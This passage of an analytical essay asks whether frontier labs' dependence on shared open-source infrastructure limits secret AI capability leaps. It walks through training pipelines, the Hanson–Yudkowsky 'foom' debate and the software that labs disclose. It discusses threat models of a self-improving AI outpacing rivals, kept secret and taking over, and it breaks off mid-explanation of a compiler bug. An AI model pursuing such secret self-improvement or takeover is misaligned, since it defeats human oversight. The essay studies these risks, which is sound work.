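# Does dependence on shared open-source infrastructure limit secret frontier AI development?

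## What frontier labs rely on, and what secrecy means here

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that develop AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the state of the art. Every frontier lab runs software that outsiders wrote, uses chips that other companies manufactured, and borrows ideas from research that other people published.

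Some people conclude that this reliance limits secret capability leaps, meaning large advances in what a lab's AI can do that outsiders do not know about while they still matter. They argue that if every lab builds from the same public parts and buys from the same few suppliers, rivals can soon catch up with a lab that gets ahead, and a big enough project will leave traces. Some also claim that the reliance lets outsiders inspect labs, because whoever maintains the software or runs the data centre could look at what a lab is doing, or demand to see it in return for access.

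Inspection of that kind would fill a gap. Brundage and colleagues write that outsiders can see little of how labs build, evaluate and safeguard their systems, and argue that a serious audit needs deep access to information that labs do not publish. Most outside assessors now work from public information and public products. Still, either claim could be true without the other. A supplier might see much of a lab's work but be unable to slow it, and rivals might keep pace with one another without any of them learning what the others have built.

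### From raw data to a working model

Commercial labs publish little about their methods, so the clearest view of how a language model is developed comes from outside the frontier. In 2026, ETH Zürich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus 1.5, a pair of language models, along with the data, code and training recipes. One model has 8 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training, and the other has 70 billion. The paper *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) documents the work from start to finish.

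The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, says that the main training stage of a leading model occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and that developing such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that its own fully open 32-billion-parameter model took 56 days on 1,024 chips, or about $2.75 million at rental prices. The steps follow much the same order at either scale.

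The first step is preparing the data. The Apertus team gathered text, images and recordings, removed broken and duplicate items, and converted the rest into tokens, the numbered units that a language model reads. An image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens, and a minute of sound becomes 2,400. One collection filled about 700 terabytes before filtering. The programs that sort and convert the data are called data tools. Ettinger and colleagues wrote their own, including duplodocus, which removes duplicates, while *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on Portuguese-language models, used an existing open-source toolkit, Datatrove.

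The next stage is pre-training, in which the model processes the tokens and adjusts its parameters to predict what follows more accurately. Apertus 1.5 started from the finished Apertus 1.0 models. The smaller model was trained on another 4 trillion tokens and the larger on another 2 trillion. This stage uses several layers of infrastructure at once.

The bottom layer is the chips. Apertus used Nvidia GH200 processors in Alps, a CSCS supercomputer, for roughly 2 million chip-hours. The chips run kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one mathematical operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. A compiler turns human-readable code into kernels that suit the chip. Some of this compiling happened while the Apertus jobs were running, so the team gave each process its own store of compiled kernels to keep the processes from competing for the same files.

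Researchers define the model in a framework, which passes the arithmetic to the kernels. PyTorch is the best-known open-source framework. Ettinger and colleagues used its built-in compiler and added custom kernels for heavy operations such as attention, the step in which a model weighs the parts of its input against one another. With these and other adjustments, they kept their chips at a little over 40 per cent of theoretical peak speed, a modest-looking figure that took a good deal of engineering to reach.

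A large model does not fit on one chip. The saved state of the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, including the extra values that training needs, came to about 1.2 terabytes. Training code therefore spreads the model and its data over many chips and synchronizes them. The Apertus team used Megatron-LM, an open-source package from Nvidia, which divides the calculation so that chips exchange few messages and keep computing while they do. In an early test described in *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), Megatron-LM kept 76 per cent of ideal efficiency with one model spread over 512 chips.

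Pre-training produces a model that predicts text. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions and work through problems. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. To produce the attempts, developers need an inference engine, the software that runs a model and returns its output, which they also need to serve the finished model. A widely used open-source engine is vLLM. In the reinforcement learning of their 32-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues assigned 20 machines to vLLM and only 8 to training, and those 8 still spent three quarters of their time waiting for vLLM's output. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia's developers similarly ran Megatron code for training and vLLM for generation on one cluster.

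In the last stage, when the model is put to use, developers connect it to a chat window, filters, web search and other components, and an inference engine answers each request. Infomaniak, a Swiss hosting company, wrote the code that lets vLLM handle images and sound for Apertus 1.5. By September 2026, the Apertus team could compare the speed of five outside providers running the larger model.

### Open source, upstream and forks

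Much of this software is open source. *The Open Source Definition* (Open Source Initiative, 2006) requires readable source code and a licence that lets anyone sell the software or give it away as part of a larger package without paying a royalty.

A neighbourhood cookbook works in much the same way. Anyone may copy its bread recipe. The version in the cookbook is *upstream*. A baker who finds that the loaf improves with less yeast can send a note to the editors, which programmers would call contributing upstream. Or she can change her own copy and tell nobody, in which case she has a *fork*, a separate copy that she alters independently. Her neighbours don't learn about the improvement, but when the cookbook prints a correction, she has to work out how it fits with her changes.

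Developers often keep their own forks of open-source projects and also contribute changes upstream. The Apertus team published its forks of Megatron-LM and of verl, a package for reinforcement learning. It also contributed upstream to inference engines, training code and attention kernels, because the existing versions did not run properly on its type of chip. According to *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* (2026), the developers of llm-d, which directs traffic among many copies of an inference engine, adopted upstream vLLM for most purposes and present llm-d as a layer above the engine, not a fork of it. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 also allow a company to keep its fork private.

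### What a lab can hide

A lab may hide that a model exists, what the model can do, or how the lab made it. Outsiders can learn any one of these without the others.

Of the things a lab can keep secret, a system's existence is the easiest to overlook. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to appear inside the labs first, and some to stay there for as long as they are in use. The public knows especially little about these systems, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists them among the main gaps in the evidence.

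Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are nearly the reverse case. Their existence is publicly known, and anyone with enough hardware can test them. Yet Xu and colleagues point out that even the strongest of these models are typically released without the data, code and recipes used to make them.

Secrecy can also be partial. In 2025 an unreleased, experimental OpenAI model solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal level. The public then knew that the model existed and one thing it could do, but could not test it on anything else.

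It also matters whom a lab keeps its work secret from. A month before the release of Apertus 1.5, some 50 engineers and experts from 15 organisations were testing it. A lab might likewise tell a government or a large customer things it keeps from its rivals.

A secret capability leap is mainly a secret about what a model can do. A rival may know that a lab has a new model and still badly underestimate it. Learning that the model exists, or something about how the lab made it, makes the leap less secret only to the extent that it helps outsiders judge the model's abilities.

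### Copied inputs and supplied inputs

A lab gets two kinds of input from outside. It can download copied inputs, such as code libraries and research papers, once and use them privately from then on. Supplied inputs, such as chips, rented computing capacity and repairs, must keep coming from identifiable suppliers.

The distinction rests on an argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) about why governments might find chips easier to regulate than software. Data and algorithms are very easy to copy. Readers can keep sharing a published paper even if the publisher takes it down, and the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Chips, by contrast, are rivalrous, meaning that capacity one user occupies is unavailable to anyone else, and excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using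 it.

The two kinds of input also differ in what the provider learns. A developer can download Megatron-LM without telling anyone what it is for. Using a supercomputer involves more contact with its operator and suppliers. CSCS engineers profiled the Apertus training jobs across the network, storage, memory and processors to speed them up, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the network equipment, had to correct a piece of its software during the earlier Apertus 1.0 work. But CSCS was a partner in the project, so its staff had good reason and full permission to look closely. A commercial cloud company may see much less of what its customers run.

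A lab can obtain some inputs once and still depend on outsiders. A downloaded library keeps working, but new chips and newly discovered faults make an old copy steadily less useful, and most users come back for updates. A chip, once bought, does not normally need its maker's permission to compute, but its owner depends on outsiders for electricity, replacements and the next generation of hardware. It therefore helps to ask, for each input, how long a lab could continue if the supply stopped.

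### When reliance would check secrecy

Reliance on an input limits a lab's secrecy only if the input is hard to replace, outsiders can learn something about the lab's capabilities from its use of the input, and those outsiders can act on what they learn. All three conditions must hold for the same input, and soon enough to matter.

*Hard to replace* here means expensive and slow to replace, and heavy use is a poor guide to that. A lab may run vLLM every day and still be able to write a substitute within months. Layers can also be easier to separate than a diagram of the stack suggests. The tools in *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) let engineers swap a faster kernel into vLLM or a rival engine, SGLang, without changing the engine's code. Users also reduce their dependence in small ways. After an update to the CSCS system software caused failures, the Apertus team packed the network components it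 needed into its own software environment, giving up some convenience so that later updates would be less disruptive.

*Showing something about capability* requires more than being noticeable. Most large data centres are easy to find in satellite images, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that finding one does not identify the models inside it. To identify them, the owners would have to distinguish AI work from other computing, and monitor and report how customers use the machines, which raises privacy problems. Even an accurate measure of the inputs can give a wrong estimate of capability. Ettinger and colleagues trained a model on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen 3, a Chinese open-weight model of the same size, and came close to its reasoning scores. This may be partly because they used outputs from Qwen models in post-training, but an observer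 who had only counted tokens would have underestimated their model.

*Being able to act* could mean withholding the input, alerting a government, or using the knowledge to catch up. A cloud company can cut off a customer, but a volunteer who maintains a code library cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, even if the volunteer suspects how they are being used. Confidentiality terms may keep a supplier that sees a lot from acting on it.

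An episode from the Apertus project shows that some of these conditions can hold without the others. Many image collections consist only of lists of web addresses, so the team had to fetch pictures from a very large number of sites, a few of which were on security blacklists. The traffic repeatedly set off the security monitoring at CSCS. Then internet providers blacklisted an outgoing address that the whole supercomputer shared, which put unrelated scientific work at risk, and the team had to pause its downloads. The team depended on an input that it could not easily replace and that outsiders controlled, and those outsiders noticed its use and acted. However, they noticed only suspicious web traffic, from which they could not tell how capable the model would be. The team and the CSCS network and security staff built a filter that rejected fewer than one in 10,000 downloads in its first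 full run.

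## The argument that projects which share outrun projects that hide

The belief that no project could get far ahead on its own is older than today's frontier labs. In late 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued about it for several weeks on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" was their word for a single AI improving itself so quickly that it soon outclasses everything else. Much of the debate was about whether a project that keeps its improvements to itself can outrun a world of projects that trade theirs.

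### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. Some tools help improve each other, as when better design software leads to better chips, which run better design software. UberTool has found a set of tools that do this unusually well, and plans to spend millions of dollars on repeated rounds of improvement. It may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps the main improvements in-house to make its own toolmakers more productive, until its costs are so low that it can emerge and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince a venture capitalist that this plan had even a tiny chance. By his count, tools improving one another have lastingly changed the growth rate of the world economy no more than three times.

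The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 published a plan for using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including improving computers. Engelbart then led a skilled team on the project for years. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. It is hard to think of a small group with a better head start on a more important technology. Yet the tools never seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

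Hanson doubted that Engelbart had missed some big idea. Even a trip forward in time to see modern software would not have helped Engelbart much, because a useful tool also needs thousands of small insights, which usually build up in a large community of people who make and use such tools. The case is imperfect evidence about secrecy, though, because Engelbart showed his work to anyone who would look. We can learn from his failure that a small team can have the right ideas early and still gain little from them, but not whether he would have done worse by hiding.

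### What narrows a winner's lead

Hanson went on to list fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the others. Several widen the gap. Competitors may have unequal resources, one win may make the next easier, or a product's quality may depend on a few crucial choices. Three of the factors that narrow the gap bear directly on shared infrastructure:

- **Interdependence.** When firms need inputs from one another, the winner's gains are partly its suppliers' gains.
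- **Information leaks.** The more competitors learn about one another's work, the more they copy the best of it.
- **Shared standards.** Competitors who build things in similar ways can understand what leaks and put it to use.

The form of life we belong to seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, whereas farming and industry spread much more evenly. Hanson attributed this difference to leaks and standards, and mainly to information becoming leakier.

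Interdependence works through payment, so the argument from it applies much better to supplied inputs than to copied ones. A chip company profits when its customers grow, but the maintainers of a code library get nothing when a lab downloads it and have no stake in what the lab does next. For copied inputs, then, any narrowing of the gap has to come from leaks and shared standards.

In "Dreams of Autarky", a 1999 essay he reposted during the debate, Hanson argued that futurists habitually underestimate how much people depend on one another. They imagine self-sufficient colonies in space, though colonies under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier and hardly anyone wants to build those. They also imagine a small group getting far ahead in technology on its own, even though innovation in each part of the world depends on innovation in all the others. He granted that small isolated groups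 keep getting more capable, but argued that small connected groups do too, and remain far more capable.

"Shared AI Wins" applied all this to AI. Hanson wrote that new technologies first appear in a wide variety of designs, such as steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes, and then settle on one that later seems obvious. Competitors then work on small variations, and those who stick with an unusual standard tend to be marginalized. He expected AI to follow the same course. He divided an AI system into its architecture, the few most basic design choices, and its content, the many smaller features and pieces of knowledge that fill in the design. If AI improved mainly by gathering content, developers with a common architecture could pool theirs, and developers who started from scratch on their own would rarely beat them. Deep architectural insights would have to be both powerful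 and plentiful to change this. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, and he thought even that was nowhere near enough for one project to take over the world.

Hanson put the chance that a single AI would jump without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 per cent, and took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10 per cent. Both estimates are for an extreme event. A lab could make a secret capability leap, such as building an AI much better than its rivals' and hiding it for a year, without coming close to taking over the world. Hanson's estimate is therefore little guide to how likely a smaller leap is.

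### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and that a company like UberTool, staffed by people, would fail. He explained why more exactly than Hanson did. Suppose a company creates 1 per cent of the progress that it uses and gets the rest from outside. If it makes its own researchers 50 per cent more productive, its overall progress speeds up by 50 per cent of 1 per cent, or 0.5 per cent, which is hard to detect. Yudkowsky wrote that a company's trade secrets are a "cherry on top" of the progress it gets from outside. A firm with better software also still buys its chips from Intel and its power from the electric company, and cannot use its private methods to improve either one.

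He also thought Engelbart's tools had improved the wrong part of the work. Cutting and pasting on a screen is easier than using a typewriter, but most of the work of writing is coming up with good sentences and arguments, which a mouse doesn't help with. If Engelbart overestimated the typewriter's share of the work by a factor of ten, an expected gain of 20 per cent would shrink to 2 per cent. Such gains also come only once. A compiler run on its own code may become 50 per cent faster, but it gets no better at finding the next improvement.

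In Yudkowsky's view, a self-improving AI would be different because it would improve its own thinking. It could also take over more and more of the work that companies now get from thousands of outside engineers. The share of progress that a project made itself, which was 1 per cent in his sum, would then rise. If a project made half of the progress it used, the same 50 per cent improvement would speed it up by a quarter, and the gain would help to produce the next one. Much of the disagreement is about how large this share could become. Hanson saw no sign that one project could ever supply most of its own progress, while Yudkowsky thought an AI eventually would.

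Yudkowsky also argued that AI projects in a sharing community would have little they could usefully share. The designs he saw at conferences were so different that he could hardly imagine any two of them exchanging what they had learned. If two programs each formed a concept of an apple, their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. Changes to a program's code would be just as hard to pass on, so each project's improvements would stay within that project.

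Hanson pointed out that if an AI took two years to become overwhelmingly powerful and outsiders noticed after one, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied, "Keeping security for two years may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of." He gave no examples there, but he had earlier mentioned the atomic bomb as a brief but supreme military advantage, and the bomb came out of a secret project.

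The faster a project can work, the less time it needs to keep a secret. Yudkowsky imagined software researchers running ten thousand times as fast as human ones. At that speed, a head start of fifty minutes would give them almost a year of work. If anything like that were possible, leaks that took a few months to spread would arrive far too late to narrow the lead.

Yudkowsky also noticed a gap in Hanson's case. He wrote that it is easier to argue that AIs will not race ahead of one another than that they will not race ahead of people. Similarly, three labs that learned freely from one another might stay level and still all be far ahead of anything that the public or governments knew about.

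### How the predictions held up

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective from about fifteen years after the debate, judges that Hanson's predictions were a little better overall and clearly better on sharing. AI designs have converged on neural networks, and largely on the transformer, so an improvement to transformers helps with language, speech and images. Developers can adapt a language model to handle pictures without enormous difficulty, and they can combine two versions of the same image generator by averaging their parameters. The common software described earlier fits this pattern, since a Swiss public project and Nvidia's own developers both trained their models with Megatron code.

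Readers who commented on the retrospective disputed part of this verdict. One argued that averaging works only for certain image models, and that a language model can learn from another only by training on its output. Another was struck by how much developers discard each time they train a new system. These are fair objections to the claim that AIs exchange what they have learned. They weaken Hanson's broader point less, since engineers at rival labs can use the same published designs and code even if their finished models exchange nothing.

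Hanson was also largely right that content would matter. Large language models, the most general systems we have, learn from an enormous quantity of human writing. Yudkowsky later cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence against this, because the 2017 program reached a superhuman level at Go without studying any human games. But Go is a closed environment with fixed rules.

Hanson was wrong about how AI developers would get their content. He had high hopes for Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that people entered by hand, and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless, and the retrospective strongly supports his view. This matters for secrecy because a community that builds a database together can expect its members to contribute, whereas a lab can collect text from the public web and train on it without contributing anything.

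The scorecard also favours Hanson on hardware. Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as clever as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, but most advances since 2012 have needed far more computing power. It now looks much less likely that someone could build a world-beating AI in a basement. However, Hanson pictured a large community of developers, and the expense of training has left only a handful of companies at the front. Hanson himself lists unequal resources and a small number of competitors among the factors that tend to widen the winner's lead over the runner-up.

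*Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, restates the general case. Hanson said that most innovation comes from many small improvements. The best locomotives, for example, improved fairly smoothly over time. Even big ideas usually need many small matching ideas before they work, which spreads out their effect. He has since written that powerful technologies which one project keeps secret for long are quite rare, and he put the probability of the whole foom scenario at much less than 1 per cent. This is a useful starting assumption, but it is drawn from technologies that people invented and improved by hand. It also allows for rare exceptions, and in AI a few exceptions might be enough to matter.

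In the same interview, AI Impacts recorded Hanson's view that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. Seven years later, that estimate looks much too long. His claim about leads could still be right, because many small steps can happen quickly. But he reached both conclusions by extrapolating from earlier technology, so the apparent error in one is some reason to doubt the other.

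Yudkowsky's main claim has barely been tested. For most of the time since the debate, people did nearly all of the research that improved AI, so labs were like Engelbart's team, which had better tools but the same brains. That has begun to change now that AI models write much of the code at the leading labs. So the good record of sharing up to the early 2020s is weak evidence about what happens once a lab's own models produce much of its progress.

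### Taking without giving

The argument also leaves out a third kind of project. Hanson compared communities that share with loners who start from scratch, but a lab can read every public paper, download every useful library and publish nothing. Yudkowsky's remark about the cherry on top describes almost exactly this kind of company.

A small calculation shows how much difference it makes. Suppose two labs have the same hardware and start with the same efficiency, meaning how much capability they get from each unit of training compute (the total arithmetic used to train a model). Doubling its efficiency lets a lab build an equally capable model with half the compute. Over some period, public progress multiplies the efficiency of everyone who can use it by *P*. One lab also has private ideas, which multiply its own efficiency by *s*. Its rival has only the public work, so it ends the period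 at *P* times its starting efficiency.

If the lab with private ideas is cut off from public work, it ends at *s* and leads its rival, which ends at *P*, only if *s* is greater than *P*. If it reads public work without publishing its own, it ends at *P* × *s*, so it leads whenever *s* is greater than 1, that is, whenever its private ideas bring any improvement.

Now let *s* be 2 and *P* be 7.5, a figure from research on algorithmic progress (improvements in methods or data that give the same capability with less training compute).

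| Lab | Efficiency at the end | Compared with the open rival |
|---|---|---|
| Open rival, with public work only | 7.5 | level |
| Cut-off lab, with private ideas only | 2 | about a quarter |
| Silent reader, with both | 15 | double |

The cut-off lab would need 3.75 times as much compute as its rival to match it. Hanson was right about this kind of loner. The silent reader finishes twice as efficient as the rival, although about three quarters of its improvement came from outside (2.9 doublings out of 3.9). A lab can get most of its knowledge from others and still be well ahead of them, so reliance on public research is poor evidence that a lab has no lead.

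The calculation assumes that private ideas and public ones work together. If a secretive lab's designs drifted too far from everyone else's, it could no longer use what others published, which is the barrier Yudkowsky described. In this calculation, public progress adds 2.9 doublings and the lab's private ideas add one, so the lab could miss about a third of public progress before losing its lead. It can easily avoid missing that much because labs have converged on similar designs and tools. A lab that trains transformers in PyTorch can adopt most of what others publish about doing so. The shared standards that Hanson expected to hold a leader back therefore also let a secretive lab use public work. They still help its rivals when something leaks, since a lab with similar systems can quickly use a leaked idea, and *s* then falls back towards 1.

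The 2 used here for *s* is only an illustration, not an estimate. Yudkowsky's sum suggests that a lab which makes a small part of the progress it uses will rarely have private ideas worth that much. But Hanson himself described how one idea could give a group a big lead. If a single group found the last missing piece of brain emulation when computers were already cheap, he wrote, it could gain enormous wealth. The group would not need to have found any of the other pieces.

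*P* can change too, because it depends on what the leading labs publish. If they all stopped publishing, public progress would come only from universities, smaller companies and others who still shared their work. If *P* fell to 1.5 over the same period, even the cut-off lab would be ahead, with an efficiency of 2. Hanson's argument therefore weakens as the best projects stop publishing.

### What silence still costs

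The comparison so far overstates the silent reader's lead because it leaves out what the lab loses by staying silent. A lab gets some kinds of help only because outsiders can see or use what it has made. If going without that help leaves the silent reader with a fraction *c* of the efficiency it would otherwise have, its lead is *s* × *c*. When *s* is 2, losing one fifth of its efficiency cuts the lead from 2 to 1.6, and losing half cuts it to 1, which means it has no lead.

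Outside testing is probably the hardest of these to do without. The thousands of small insights in Hanson's account of Engelbart come from users as well as builders. A private system has few users, and most of them work in the same building and try the same sorts of things. A lab can partly solve this by selling an older model while keeping the newest one private. Its customers will then find the faults that the two models share, but not those unique to the new one.

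Secrecy also makes repairs harder, though this is a smaller disadvantage. When people find a bug in a program, Yudkowsky observed during the debate, they generally report it to the program's developers and rely on them to fix it everywhere. A secret lab can download those fixes like anyone else. It has more trouble with faults that appear only in its private changes, or only when it runs the software on far more chips than other users do, because asking for help would mean describing what it is doing. It has to fix such faults itself, and then fit each public update around its own changes. Firms sometimes release code they could have kept private partly to avoid this work.

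Secrecy also makes recruiting harder. Researchers build their reputations on work that other people can see, so a lab that publishes nothing offers them less of a career and gives them less to judge it by. Investors also have less evidence to go on. Hanson's venture capitalist was asked to believe in astonishing gains from a company that had chosen to show nobody anything. Engelbart's team ran short of money even though it had shown people a great deal.

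These disadvantages grow over time. A lab that already has its staff, money and chips could probably work in secret for six months with little harm, but several years of secrecy would leave it with untested systems, an ageing fork and fewer good applicants. The harm also depends on how much of the work still needs people. If a lab's own models can look for faults, repair its code and carry out research, the lab needs less of all three kinds of help, and long secrecy does it less harm.

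## The open-source software inside frontier labs, and what it reveals

Every frontier lab has disclosed something about its software in technical reports, engineering posts or job advertisements. A lab's report that it trained a particular model with PyTorch is conclusive for that model. A job advertisement asking for PyTorch experience is weaker evidence. The lab probably uses PyTorch, but it may only be planning to, or the hiring manager may have copied an old advertisement.

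### What the labs say they run

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, has disclosed a great deal about its software. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company estimates that its V4 models trail the best closed ones in reasoning by about three to six months, within the one-year limit that Brundage and colleagues set for the frontier. Its engineers built on PyTorch. V4's design would have needed hundreds of PyTorch's small standard operations, but they replaced most of these with larger combined kernels written in TileLang, a public language for programming chips. They added Z3, a general-purpose logic solver that predates today's language models, to check the arithmetic inside those kernels. To save memory, they used TorchFX, a PyTorch tool that traces a model's calculations, to work out how the chips could discard some results and recompute them later.

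DeepSeek also replaced Nvidia's cuBLAS library, which many developers keep. cuBLAS multiplies large tables of numbers very quickly, but the last digits of an answer can depend on what else the chip is processing in the same batch. DeepSeek wanted identical results every time, partly to make faults easier to trace, so it used its own library, DeepGEMM, throughout. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), most layers of a later model need only 15 kernels to read a prompt and 11 to write the answer. Those kernels come from libraries such as DeepGEMM and FlashMLA, both of which DeepSeek publishes.

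OpenAI has disclosed the most about two models that it gave away. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that OpenAI trained them on Nvidia H100 chips with PyTorch, kernels written in Triton, and Flash Attention, a published way of computing attention with less memory. OpenAI itself released Triton, a language for writing kernels, as open source. It is reasonable to infer that OpenAI trains its best closed models with the same tools, since a company has little reason to maintain a second set for its lesser models.

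OpenAI's *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* (2021) describes running research on 7,500 machines with Kubernetes, open-source software that assigns programs to computers. OpenAI also used Ray, which spreads Python programs over many machines, to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both disclosures are old, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI runs now.

The evidence about Anthropic comes more from job advertisements. In one for engineers who program Nvidia-style chips, Anthropic listed experience with Triton, Flash Attention, the internals of PyTorch and JAX, and NCCL, Nvidia's library for sending messages between chips, as useful. Another, copied on The Rundown AI's jobs board, is for people to add features to Anthropic's own training code. Applicants should have trained large language models or know JAX, PyTorch or Google's TPU chips well. Anthropic also hires engineers to write kernels for the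 TPU. It is fairly safe to conclude from these advertisements that Anthropic writes many of its own kernels. They are weaker evidence that it trains Claude in both PyTorch and JAX, because an applicant could qualify by knowing only one.

One xAI job advertisement comes closer to stating directly what the company uses. In the copy on the jobs site refresh.cv, xAI listed JAX, the XLA compiler, NCCL, Triton and CUDA (Nvidia's system for programming its chips) under the heading "Tech Stack". In another advertisement on the same site, xAI mentions Spark, Ray and Kubernetes for handling data and SGLang for inference, and asks for experience of building "bespoke libraries". xAI is now part of SpaceX, and in a more recent advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff*, SpaceXAI prefers applicants who have helped to develop inference engines such as SGLang or vLLM. Someone with that background could help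 a company to run vLLM, alter it or write a replacement.

Google and Meta wrote much of the open-source software that other frontier labs download. JAX, XLA and Kubernetes began at Google, and PyTorch began at Meta. Google trains its Gemini models with JAX and Pathways, an internal system that coordinates large numbers of chips. Meta trained its Llama 3 models with PyTorch and its own modified version of NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs.

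| Lab | Stated by the lab | Suggested by job advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | PyTorch, TileLang, Z3, its own DeepGEMM and FlashMLA | – |
| OpenAI | PyTorch, Triton, Flash Attention; in earlier years Kubernetes and Ray | Spark, Kafka, Flink |
| Anthropic | XLA | PyTorch, JAX, Triton, NCCL, Spark, Kafka, Flink |
| xAI | JAX, XLA, CUDA, Triton, NCCL | PyTorch, SGLang or vLLM, Ray, Kubernetes, Spark, Kafka, Flink |
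| Google | JAX, Pathways | – |
| Meta | PyTorch, its own fork of NCCL | – |

Every lab in the table appears to use PyTorch, JAX or both. The labs share less of the software that runs closest to the chips, where they write many of their own kernels. An engineer moving between these labs would recognise most of the tools, which supports the earlier point about shared standards.

### Data tools, and how far to trust an advertisement

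Spark, Kafka and Flink are tools for moving and sorting large amounts of data. Advertisements for data engineers in 2026 show how widely the labs share such tools:

| Tool | What it does | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spark | Processes large batches of data | Named | Named | Named |
| Kafka | Carries streams of records between programs | Named | Named | Named |
| Flink | Transforms those streams as they arrive | Named | Named | Named |
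| Airflow | Schedules the steps of a data job | Named | Named | – |
| Trino | Answers queries about stored data | Named | – | Named |
| Iceberg | Organises stored files into tables | Named | – | – |
| Parquet | A file format for such tables | – | Named | – |
| ClickHouse | Searches logs and similar records quickly | – | – | Named |
| Ray | Spreads Python programs over many machines | – | – | – |

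Two smaller companies, Thinking Machines Lab and Together AI, also mentioned Spark and Kafka. So the leading labs seem to have settled on much the same software.

However, a dash in this table is very weak evidence that a lab doesn't use the software. None of xAI's data-engineering advertisements mentioned Ray, but the xAI advertisement on refresh.cv did. None of OpenAI's mentioned ClickHouse, although OpenAI uses it to monitor its own computers. OpenAI mentioned Iceberg but not Parquet, yet Iceberg tables usually consist of Parquet files, so OpenAI very probably has many of them.

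The entries marked "Named" have a different weakness. A lab's data engineers may handle customer conversations, bills and server logs as well as training text. Kafka and Flink are designed for records that arrive continuously, which seems to fit chat traffic better than a fixed collection of web pages. A job advertisement for a Flink expert therefore doesn't establish that the lab used Flink to prepare training data.

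### What stays private

The model card for gpt-oss illustrates what a lab will and won't disclose. OpenAI gave the model's number of layers, the public software used in training and the chip time, which was 2.1 million hours for the larger model. It described the training data in little more than a sentence, as trillions of tokens of text with an emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge. It said the reinforcement learning techniques were similar to those used for o3, a closed model whose training it had not published in detail either. These disclosures don't give someone with the same chips and the same release of PyTorch enough information to make gpt-oss.

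The open-source software doesn't include a frontier lab's training recipe: which data to use and in what order, when to change the settings, and which of many plausible improvements work. Labs also keep their reinforcement learning environments private. These are collections of tasks, with simulated tools for the model to use and programs to check its answers. A lab can run a public inference engine inside a private environment without the engine's maintainers learning what the model is being trained to do.

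Even DeepSeek, which describes its methods in unusual detail, is brief about its data. Its engineers explain that they trained separate versions of V4 to specialise in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate all of them. They report pre-training the larger model on 33 trillion tokens of text. A rival could try the method but would have to find its own training data.

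Cluster management is only partly shared. Anyone can install Kubernetes, but OpenAI's engineers wrote in 2021 that companies rarely run a single Kubernetes system as large as theirs, and that doing so takes special care. A lab learns how to do this by watching its own machines break down. SpaceXSI, which runs the Colossus supercomputers and makes the Grok models, seeks people in its job advertisement *Software Engineer* to take charge of both the machines and the software that manages them, which it wouldn't need to do if public software did the whole job.

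The software layers that labs share most reveal the least about their models' capabilities. Two labs can use the same framework and kernels and still train very different models, because their data and training recipes differ.

### A fault in a borrowed compiler

A lab's use of outside software sometimes becomes public because something goes wrong. In August and early September 2025, many users of Anthropic's Claude complained that its answers had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* summarises the technical postmortem that Anthropic later published.

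Two of the three faults were in Anthropic's own set-up. The company had sent some requests to the wrong group of servers, affecting 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. It had also misconfigured some servers that used Google's TPU chips, which corrupted some output from three models. The third fault was in XLA, Google's compiler for the TPU.

To pick its next token, a language model first gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Sampling code then sets aside the unlikely tokens and chooses at random among the rest, with likelier tokens chosen more often. Finding the most likely tokens, an operation called top-k, takes time if the chips must do it exactly. XLA offers a faster, approximate version that may miss a few candidates, which normally does no harm.

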